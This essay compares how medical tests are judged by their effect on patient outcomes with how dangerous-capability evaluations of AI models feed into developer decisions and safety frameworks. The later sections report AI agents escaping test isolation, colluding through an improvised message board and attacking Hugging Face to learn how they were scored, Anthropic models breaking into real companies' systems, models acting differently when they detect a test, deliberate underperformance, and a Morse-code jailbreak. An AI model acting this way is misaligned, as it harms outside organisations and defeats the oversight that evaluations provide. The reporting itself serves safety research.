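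Merlin and colleagues recommend working through the links in order, because the findings at one link may make the next unnecessary. If a test is less safe than the test it is compared with and no more accurate, it does net harm and the evaluation can end there. The evaluation can also end if the result would not change what doctors do, since the test then adds no benefit. The full chain is most necessary when the test is more accurate, because it may then identify a different kind of patient.

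Linked evidence can overestimate or underestimate a test's benefit. The LOOP investigators planned their trial by linking assumptions about detection, untreated risk and the effect of anticoagulants, and they probably overestimated the benefit. In SCOT-HEART, a calculation that linked the scan to the number of new prescriptions would have left out most of the apparent benefit.

### Can a change in management stand in for better health?

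Studies of management, meaning doctors' decisions about treatment and further tests, are much quicker than studies of patients' health. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) examines when a change in management is good evidence that patients will benefit. It identifies two critical assumptions. The test must improve accuracy, so that doctors are mostly changing their minds for the right reasons, and the new decisions must lead to better health than the old ones.

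In the most common kind of study, doctors record a plan before the scan and another after it, as in Fineberg's study of head CT. A large American registry used this method for PET scans in cancer patients, and doctors changed their decision about whether to treat in more than a third of cases. When the original plan was a biopsy, PET might have let doctors avoid it in three quarters of cases. But this method can exaggerate the effect of the test, because a doctor who knows that a scan is coming may write down "surgery" more casually than one who is about to book the operating theatre. Studies that record what doctors actually did are more reliable, and trials that randomise patients to have the test or not are better still.

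Even an accurate record of changed decisions may not show a benefit. In women with breast cancer, MRI finds additional tumours that conventional imaging misses, and some of these women have more extensive surgery as a result, which might control the cancer better. Other women have false alarms, which lead to extra biopsies and sometimes to an unnecessary mastectomy. A count of changed operations would include both groups. Staub and colleagues note that nobody was sure whether the larger operations improved health, and that a later randomised trial found no reduction in repeat operations after MRI.

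Sometimes the change in management is itself the benefit, as when a test spares patients a futile chest operation or a needless invasive examination. Evaluators then need to check only that the test doesn't also lead doctors to withhold useful care. Management studies can also show that a test isn't worth using for its information, if it changes no decisions.

*Linking the evidence*, another review by Staub's group, found 47 assessments that relied on studies of intermediate outcomes, such as changes in patient management. The assessors did not consistently discuss whether these were valid substitutes for health outcomes.

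### Following patients from the test to the outcome

A test-treatment trial avoids these assumptions by measuring health directly. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the design with a trial of 126 outpatients who had difficulty swallowing, which can lead to pneumonia if food or liquid enters the lungs.

To find out whether a test improves outcomes, investigators can randomly assign patients to different tests and compare the health of everyone assigned to each. They first decide which treatment should follow each result, and doctors then treat patients accordingly. One trial compared an X-ray examination of swallowing with an examination that used a flexible camera and checked sensation in the throat. Depending on the result, patients would either change their diet and swallowing habits or have a feeding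 tube. Pneumonia developed in 14 of the 76 patients in the X-ray group and 6 of the 50 in the camera group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hot and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 986 patients to detect a difference of that size reliably.

Comparing everyone matters because the test itself sorts patients into groups. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from fertility treatment. Doctors used a laparoscope (a camera passed through the abdominal wall) to examine either all the women before insemination or only those for whom insemination had failed. The investigators compared how often treatment changed, but counted only women who had the examination. Treatment changed for 13 of 23 (57%) in the selective group and 31 of 64 (48%) in the other. Each group had 77 women, so the true proportions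 were 17% and 40%. Selective examination appeared to increase treatment changes slightly when it had greatly reduced them, because the published comparison left out women who had become pregnant and no longer needed the examination.

Investigators also have to decide how much freedom to give doctors in choosing treatment. A trial that dictates a treatment for every result shows what the test could achieve with full compliance, while one that lets doctors use their own judgement shows what would happen in ordinary practice, including reluctance like that of the Australian lung surgeons. In either case, investigators need to record the steps between test and outcome. Otherwise, if outcomes do not differ, they cannot tell whether the new test was too similar to the old one, the doctors ignored it, or the treatment failed.

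### Randomising only people whose results disagree

Patients who get the same result from two tests should receive the same treatment whichever test the doctor uses. Replacing one test with the other can therefore benefit only people whose results disagree, apart from any effect of the procedures themselves. For this reason, some investigators give both tests to everyone and randomise only the patients with conflicting results to the treatment indicated by either the old test or the new one. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, call this a randomised discordance trial. In one published example, it needed just over a quarter as many participants as a conventional trial.

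Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, work through a hypothetical trial based on a real study, FOAM. Doctors can check whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open with either an ultrasound scan using foam or an X-ray using dye. Elzner and colleagues assume that 20% of women have blocked tubes, and that the two tests have these properties:

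| | Foam ultrasound | X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 85% |
| Specificity | 94% | 84% |

The tests must disagree for at least 2% of women with blocked tubes and 10% of the others, or 8.4% overall. Elzner and colleagues also assume that a correct diagnosis raises a woman's chance of having a baby by 10 percentage points, whether or not her tubes are blocked. Among women with conflicting results, 58% of those treated according to the ultrasound would have a baby, compared with 48% of those treated according to the X-ray. The trial would need 780 such women, and finding them would require testing 9,286. On the same assumptions, a conventional trial would need about 111,000 women.

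The 8.4% figure applies only in the most favourable case, where the ultrasound is right whenever the tests disagree. If the tests made mistakes independently, they would disagree for about 21% of women, but the X-ray would be right in many of these cases. The average gain from following the ultrasound would fall to about 4 points, and investigators would have to test about 23,000 women. This is still far fewer than in a conventional trial, but more than double the first estimate. Investigators therefore need to know how often the tests disagree and which one is right when they do. They cannot work this out from sensitivity and specificity alone.

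In a discordance trial, everyone has to undergo both tests, which may be unethical if one is dangerous and impossible if the first affects the second. Doctors know their patients have conflicting results, which may make them more cautious than usual. The design also cannot measure the effects of the test procedures themselves. Hot and colleagues mention a trial of X-rays of the fallopian tubes in which women benefited from oil-based dye instead of water-based dye. A discordance trial would have missed this because every woman would have received both dyes.

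Another option is to give everyone both tests and reveal only one result for each person, chosen at random. Investigators can analyse this as a conventional trial and then look separately at the patients whose results disagreed. If there is only one test, they can randomise people to have their result revealed or kept secret. In one trial of 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly, doctors saw the results of an ultrasound of the umbilical artery for only one group. They were urged not to admit women in that group to hospital if the scan was normal.

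### Dilution

Dilution is the shrinking of a trial's measured effect because most participants receive the same treatment whichever test they have. The size of the effect in the whole trial is:

difference among everyone = share of people whose care changes × difference among those people

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks give the example of a new test with a sensitivity 20 percentage points higher than the old one, in a group where 20% of people are ill. The new test changes care for 20% × 20%, or 4%, of the participants. If treatment lowers these people's risk of a bad outcome from 30% to 20%, their risk falls by 10 percentage points, but the average risk across all participants falls by only 0.4 points.

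A small difference is hard to distinguish from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm of a trial:

people per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of the bad outcome in the two arms. In a trial of only the people whose care changes, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 per arm. If investigators randomise everyone, the answer depends on what happens to the other 96%:

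| Who takes part | Rate with old test | Rate with new test | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 4% whose care changes | 30% | 20% | 290 |
| Everyone, if only the 4% can have the outcome | 1.2% | 0.8% | 9,700 |
| Everyone, if the others also have a 30% risk | 30% | 29.6% | 205,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a difference 25 times smaller requires 625 times as many people if the part in square brackets stays the same. In the last row of the table, that part rises from 0.37 to 0.42, so the trial has to be about 700 times as large as the trial of the 4%. In the middle row, it falls to about 0.02 because outcomes are rare in the whole group and vary less by chance, so the trial has to be about 33 times as large.

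Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks write that investigators must inflate the sample "by 25 times", which is 1 divided by 4%, the share of people whose care changes. To find 290 such people per arm, investigators would have to test 7,250 per arm. This calculation is right for a discordance trial. For a trial that randomises everyone, 25 is close to correct only when the outcome is rare and occurs only in people whose care changes. It is far too low for outcomes such as death from any cause, which also happen to people whose care is the same with either test.

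The choice of outcome affects how many patients a trial needs. The PREDICT-1 trial could show a clear effect with fewer than 2,000 patients because the skin test confirmed an allergic reaction only in people whose care the gene test would have changed. A trial that measured every hospital admission would have needed far more patients. But investigators who measure a narrow outcome can miss other harms, so they still need to look for side effects.

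### What surveys of the trials have found

*Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (Siontis and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 140 randomised trials, which made 153 comparisons between tests. Patients had significantly better outcomes in 28 comparisons (18%). The review found no correlation between changes in health and changes in the number of further tests or treatments.

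El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies*, randomly sampled 7,500 of the almost 57,000 records from their search of a medical database. They found 103 trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and estimated that the database held about 781 such trials. Only 12 of the 103 had a statistically significant result. Of the 41 trials that reported deaths, one found a significant reduction, which is about as many as chance alone would be expected to produce if no test affected deaths.

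The Dutch trial of PET before lung surgery had only 188 patients, so its estimate that PET cut deaths by two thirds is probably too large. In a Danish study, patients who had PET-CT lived no longer than those who did not.

Eleven trials found a significant difference in illness or complications, which El Dib and colleagues define broadly. In five, the difference was in procedures, such as futile chest operations or emergency caesareans. One measured side effects of the test, and another measured how many people with chest pain could go home. Only four measured illness itself, such as bleeding or babies who were small at birth. Fewer operations and nights in hospital are benefits, but these trials offer little evidence that better tests often make patients healthier by improving treatment.

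These trials also offer little evidence that better tests don't improve outcomes, because most of them were small. The median trial in El Dib and colleagues' sample had 248 patients. If 30% of the control group had a bad outcome, a trial that size could reliably detect only a fall to about 15%. If a test changed care for 4% of patients, the overall rate would fall only to 28.8%, even if treatment prevented every bad outcome among them.

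El Dib and colleagues calculated how many of the trials could reliably detect a 25% reduction. Among those without a significant result, 2 of the 40 that measured deaths and 10 of the 52 that measured illness or complications could do so. In those 12 cases, the new test probably did not reduce the outcome by 25% or more. The other nonsignificant results are inconclusive.

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks made the same point in reply to Siontis and colleagues. About a third of the 140 trials evaluated diagnostic tests, and these had a median of 372 patients. The two also objected to counting tests and treatments as a sign of better decisions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill and that doctors treat 100 people whichever test they use. With the old test, 60 of those treated are ill, and with the new one 90 are, so 30 more ill people receive treatment though the number of treatments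 is the same. A test that leaves doctors unsure can also lead to more investigations, as the exercise electrocardiogram did.

A tally of changed treatments doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse. It therefore can't establish that tests rarely work by improving decisions, or that a particular test helps. Researchers often have no better evidence. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* examined studies of rules that combine symptoms and test results to guide a diagnosis. Few of the studies reported patient outcomes, and most used doctors' decisions to test or treat as their main outcome.

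### Biased trials and unclear claims

The 2017 review of bias by Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues examined a different set of 103 trials, published between 2004 and 2007, and judged 101 of them to be at risk of bias by the standard criteria. Only 5 trials blinded patients to which test was guiding their care, and only 4 blinded doctors. Twenty-five trials left more than 10% of participants out of the main analysis. The trials were also small, with a median of 166 people per arm, compared with 425 in ordinary trials from about the same time. Trials of tests usually need more people than ordinary trials because of dilution.

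Some of these faults are inherent in trials of tests. Doctors have to know a test result to use it. In one trial of patients with suspected lung clots, investigators blinded doctors by sending them false scan reports for patients whom a quicker set of tests had already cleared. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues point out that this took the decision away from the treating doctors, so the result might not apply to ordinary care. Patients also react to which test they get. In another trial, people with a suspected fracture who had an MRI scan were more likely to return their questionnaires than people who knew they had not had one.

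Bias of this kind tends to make treatments look better than they are, while small samples make real effects easy to miss. Some of the positive results in the surveys could therefore be spurious, and many of the negative ones could be uninformative.

El Dib and colleagues think that the 12 positive trials show that such research is feasible, and that it needs more money and expertise. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks prefer models that link evidence about each way a test might affect health, because a valid trial is often too large or too slow to be practical. Their argument is strongest for tests that change care for only a few people and aim to reduce a common outcome, because the effect is so diluted that a trial would have to be very large. But the models depend on assumptions about the patients whose care changes, and often nobody has studied those patients. A trial restricted to people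 with conflicting test results, or a trial of treatment in newly found cases, can supply that evidence much more cheaply than a full trial of the test.

Both approaches require evaluators to specify how the test is supposed to help. *Methodological review reveals essential gaps and inconsistencies in clinical claims, effects, and outcomes* (Dinnes, Davenport and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in 45 assessments of tests, which covered 50 questions. The assessors almost always described where the test would fit into patients' care, but its claimed benefit was easy to identify in only 28 of the 50. In 54%, the plan had no outcome matching at least one way the test might work, usually by saving time or making doctors more confident. For example, an assessment of bedside ultrasound for trauma that omitted the time to surgery would have left out the main reason investigators expected the test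 to help.

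## How does the argument apply to evaluations of AI models?

An evaluation of an AI model starts a chain much like the medical one. Testers measure what the model can do and compare the result with a capability threshold. The developer, or sometimes a government, decides how to respond. Engineers may then add safeguards, or managers may delay or restrict the release. If every step works, fewer people outside the company come to harm.

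| Medicine | AI | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Testers set the model dangerous tasks | They do not bring out an ability that the model has |
| Result and diagnosis | Testers judge whether the model has crossed a threshold | The score is ambiguous |
| Choice of treatment | The developer or a government decides what to do | Cost or competition outweighs the result |
| Treatment given | Engineers add safeguards, or the release changes | Users get round the safeguards |
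| Outcome | Outsiders suffer less harm | Attackers use a different model |

Several writers on AI safety have argued that test results need to lead to action. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether the findings influence deployment decisions. Testers may miss a capability, people may misunderstand its significance, or other priorities may override an accurate result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists possible responses, including technical protections, restricted access, a delayed release and further investigation, and warns that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk".

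### Agreeing on the response in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. In his main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined person from getting that advice. It would also have to protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them.

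Karnofsky thinks that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a commitment. Those who think dangerous models will arrive soon can expect protections soon, and those who doubt it lose little beyond the cost of testing. Evaluators also know from the commitment what to measure, namely how close a model is to the "tripwire" that triggers the protections.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a similar case in *METR Updates & Research Directions* (2024). She asked for evaluations on which a higher score means a more dangerous model and a particular score means that the developer needs protections. Her colleague Chris Painter, who led a team that worked on what dangerous-capability evaluations should be used for, writes in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that the common answer includes setting thresholds that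 trigger stronger information security.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to identify the decision before they design the test. Gekker and colleagues imagine an official deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. If the official is worried about employees of the power station or waterworks, testing whether the model can research a target from outside is of little use, because employees already know the place. A more useful test is whether the model can help someone move between computers on the network undetected. They also want experts to settle the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute does more damage once the results are in and an important decision depends on them.

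### Multiplying the links

Suppose a developer tests a model that people could misuse. The share of the harm that the whole process averts is:

share of harm averted = chance the evaluation detects the danger × chance the developer acts × share of misuse blocked × share not displaced

The chance that the developer acts is the chance once the evaluation has detected the danger. Displacement means that people whom one model's safeguards have blocked do the same thing with another. With invented numbers:

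| Version | Detects | Acts | Blocks | Not displaced | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Perfect evaluation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Perfect safeguards | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 24% |
| Displacement halved, from 70% to 35% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Everything perfect except displacement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Full displacement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

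Making the evaluation perfect adds about 2 percentage points, while halving displacement adds 23. If displacement is complete, the process averts nothing, even with a perfect evaluation.

As in the screening programme, better tests matter much more when detection is the weakest step. If the evaluation found the danger only 30% of the time but displacement were 10%, the process would again avert 19% of the harm (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). An evaluation that always found the danger would raise that to 65%.

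In the formula, everything the safeguards achieve counts as a benefit of the evaluation, which is right only if the developer would have added no safeguards without it. A developer that put the same safeguards on every model would avert 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, without testing anything. The evaluation could then help only by showing which models did not need the safeguards, just as a medical test can help patients avoid a treatment they don't need.

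Improving one link can also weaken another. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Crossing one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. In the example, suppose stricter safeguards blocked 95% of misuse instead of 80%, but their cost lowered the developer's chance of acting from 90% to 70%. The process would then avert 18% of the harm, slightly less than before.

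### Displacement

When a doctor refuses to prescribe opioids, the patient may get them from another doctor. Safeguards on an AI model have the same limitation whenever someone can use another model, a search engine or a human expert instead.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much risk a model adds. The developer first estimates the risk without releasing the model, based on how long it takes to cause the harm and how many people would spend that much time. It then estimates the risk of releasing the model without safeguards. Finally, it measures how long testers need to get around the safeguards and uses that time to estimate the risk of releasing the model with them. The risk added by the protected model is this last estimate minus the first.

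Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 people would spend at least two months on causing a certain harm, 70 of them at least four months, 40 at least six months and 10 at least a year. The harm takes a year without AI, two months with a model that has no safeguards and six months with the same model once safeguards are added. Then 10 people would attempt it without AI, 150 with the unprotected model and 40 with the protected one, so the safeguards stop 110 people from attempting it.

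Now suppose that another company offers a weaker model with no safeguards, which brings the time down to four months. Of the 110 people, 30 would be willing to spend that long and would switch to the weaker model. The safeguards stop only 80, so displacement is 30 out of 110, or 27%. If the other model were just as good as the first, all 110 would switch and displacement would be 100%. A laboratory test of the safeguards would show no difference, because they would be just as hard to get round as before.

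The value of safeguards also depends on whom they stop. When a developer publishes a model's weights, skilled users can remove its safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of such releases that removable safeguards can still deter opportunists, the least capable of the people who would misuse the model. They also get in the way of people who use the model for defence, such as security researchers looking for flaws to fix. On this analysis, safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they deter, plus any irreversible harm they avoid, outweighs the defensive work they hinder and any other benefits that users lose.

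Developers can replace one another too. If a careful company delays a model and a careless one releases something equivalent the next month, the delay protects the public for only a month. Karnofsky regards this as a problem for most ways of reducing AI risk. He suggests an "escape clause" that lets a company drop its commitments if a competitor without similar ones is close to building a more capable model. Companies would then not have to keep commitments that protect nobody, but a company may invoke the clause just when the danger is greatest.

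A delay can still be useful. Suppose safeguards keep an ability out of attackers' hands for six months before other models catch up, and misuse would have been constant over two years. The safeguards then prevent at most a quarter of that misuse. But if defenders use the six months to repair the systems that attackers would have targeted, they may also prevent some of the later harm, a benefit the formula leaves out.

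### Where the analogy strains

In most of medicine, the person tested is the one who stands to benefit. Testers examine an AI model to protect other people. Blood banks also test donations to protect someone else, the recipient, but a blood bank loses little by throwing away one bag. An AI developer may lose a great deal of money by withholding a model, while outsiders bear most of the harm if it releases the model.

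Suppose that holding back a safe model loses 1 unit of value, and holding back a dangerous one gains society 14. The ratio is the same as in the screening programme, so the treatment threshold, above which the model should be held back, is again 6.7%. A developer that gives harm to outsiders a tenth of its true weight would see a gain of 1.4, so its threshold would be 1 / (1.4 + 1), or 42%. If an evaluation suggested a 27% chance that the model was dangerous, the developer would release it, even though holding it back would be better for society. Karnofsky expects that voluntary commitments alone will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thinks that regulation will eventually have to back those commitments.

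A tumour also cannot tell that it is being scanned, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they do in ordinary use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the possibility of a model deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Some researchers have proposed training the model on the tested task to force it to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known security flaws, but it fails for skills that no human has, because nobody can supply the training examples.

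Even without any deception, a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. In one early cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can establish that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that evaluators may still give models less computing power, fewer attempts and poorer tools than later users will have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its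 release.

A high score can mislead as well. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which novices try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Since nobody can run this experiment, evaluators use easier substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks or written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy exam probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, unless the testers failed to bring out its abilities. But passing proves little, because a novice also needs practical skill, materials and a place to work, and the model may have memorised the answers from its training data. Such exams are like a sensitive test with poor specificity, which is more useful for ruling out a disease than for confirming it.

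As models improve, more of them pass the easy exams, which makes the results harder to act on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky, who now works for the company, calls this the "grey zone". Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks that he and others overestimated how much the world would learn from capability evaluations.

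AI evaluators cannot check their tests against a reference standard in hundreds of cases, as medical researchers do. There are only a few leading models, new ones replace them within months, and nobody wants to wait for a disaster to find out which are dangerous. No one can currently measure the 90% chance of detection in the example. Investigators can randomise people to have a model's help or not, but they cannot run a randomised trial of the model's release. To estimate whether an evaluation reduces harm, they have to link separate pieces of evidence, as medical evaluators do for tests that have never had a trial.

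### When the test does the harm

The formula so far leaves out the danger of the evaluation itself:

net harm averted = (harm from misuse × share averted) − harm from the safeguards − harm from testing

If misuse of the invented model would do 100 units of harm, the process would prevent about 19. If testing did 5 units of harm and the safeguards did none, the net gain would be 14. With full displacement, the only effect would be the 5 units of harm from testing.

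A real example of this term occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

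Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and read many unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned fixes.

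The attack led Anthropic to search its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model extracted data from a real company, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its own tests. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

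Such incidents are rare per test. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs found six in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. But developers run a huge number of tests, and the search missed the fourth incident.

The risk of running the test also tends to rise with the ability being tested, whereas a blood test is no more dangerous when the patient has the disease. A weak model that escaped from a test would achieve little. Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so the most capable version of the model runs with the least protection.

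Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. This suggests that developers can remove much of the risk, as hospitals did by sterilising needles. But OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

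In July, Anthropic thought that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The incidents revealed more severe misbehaviour than its pre-release evaluations had indicated, and they harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part.

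### Uses that do not trigger a safeguard

Evaluators often reply that their work has value even if it never causes a developer to hold back a model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can show a model to be safe, but they write that evaluations help researchers understand how abilities develop, give society warning of jobs that AI may automate, and give policymakers shared facts to argue from. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes describes METR's basic mission as making sure that dangerous developments in AI do not take the world by surprise.

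This work need not involve a threshold. METR timed how long skilled people take to do various tasks and then checked which of the tasks AI models could complete. *The most important graph in AI right now* reports that the length of task models could manage was doubling roughly every seven months. A government can use such a trend to plan. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* favors measurements of this kind because a pass-or-fail test is informative only around the time models start to pass it.

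Most of these uses still need someone to act, though not necessarily the developer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may want to tell others so they can reduce it. A hospital or a software company could then strengthen its defences, which would help no matter which model the attackers used.

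Informing governments could also reduce displacement, because a law can bind every developer in a market. If regulation cut displacement in the invented example from 70% to 20%, and governments were certain to act on a detected danger, the process would avert 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, of the harm. A 34% chance that governments acted would avert as much harm on average as a 90% chance that one company did. People who want to influence laws can reasonably design different evaluations from people who want to influence a single release.

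An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that this route to lower risk does not exist. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, assumes in its published reasoning that regulations will require outside audits and action on worrying results. The adviser sees no such regulations and knows of no case in which an outside evaluation has forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. Evaluators also depend on companies for access to models, so criticising those companies publicly is risky. The adviser quotes METR's chief executive as saying that she would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements had left it without formal permission to raise the alarm.

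Commenters on the post point out that the European Union, California, New York and South Korea have laws on AI, and one believes evaluators helped get them passed. Another argues that lawmakers find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist. These replies weaken the claim that evaluations have no effect on policy, but they do not fully answer the main charge, since a law can make companies test their models and publish the results without making them hold back a dangerous one.

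The second charge is that evaluations work as publicity. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, observes that a frightening result also advertises a powerful product. Developers can choose which results to feature and which evaluators to help. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If a model schemes against its users in a test, people already worried about scheming see proof of the danger, while sceptics point out that the testers set up the situation to produce it.

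Leicht's most serious concern is that people get used to alarming results followed by an ordinary release. If nothing goes wrong, opponents of regulation can cite that release as a reason to ignore the next warning. In the formula, this would lower the chance of acting on later evaluations. If that chance fell from 90% to 50%, the share of harm averted would drop from 19% to 11%, even if the evaluations stayed just as accurate.

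Someone at METR, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes the opposite view of this delay. Political willingness to act may be much higher in future, and an organisation that has kept measuring how dangerous AI systems are could then help governments respond sensibly. Both effects are plausible, and they depend on how evaluators present results in the meantime. Leicht, who still considers evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy, suggests that each set of results should lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Evaluators should also make clear whether the results concern the present model or the direction of progress. Outsiders could later check whether a warning had been wrong, or whether the evaluators had never claimed that the model was dangerous.

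## Do AI evaluation results change what developers do?

Evaluation results sometimes change what developers do. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a model, restricted access to it or added protections after testing it. But some of the best-known pauses of 2026 followed accidents and had little to do with evaluation results. An evaluation makes a difference only if the developer would have acted differently without it, so we need to know what prompted each decision.

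### How frameworks tie thresholds to actions

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will respond as its models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting a model's release, and for halting its development, if a worrying ability appears before the protections against it are ready. Companies also set out when they will run evaluations and say they intend these to bring out a model's full abilities.

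OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have them during development, because such a model could do serious damage from inside the company.

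OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

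Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, explains that each level comes with an approach to reducing the risk and a recommended degree of security.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It now publishes risk reports that estimate how dangerous its systems are, given their abilities and the protections around them.

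*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified an AI capability that would make them pause development, or searched systematically for risks they had not thought of.

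These scores are for policy documents, some of which have since changed. A company's response to a bad result may also be better or worse than the precision of its policy suggests. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but it paused some training that summer. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which the company had to apply in August, looks like an exception to the reviewers' complaint about pausing.

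### When a rival skips the protections

Some frameworks contain a version of the escape clause that Karnofsky suggests for companies whose rivals make no similar commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not cite this clause in its announcements about Astra, the model that reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.

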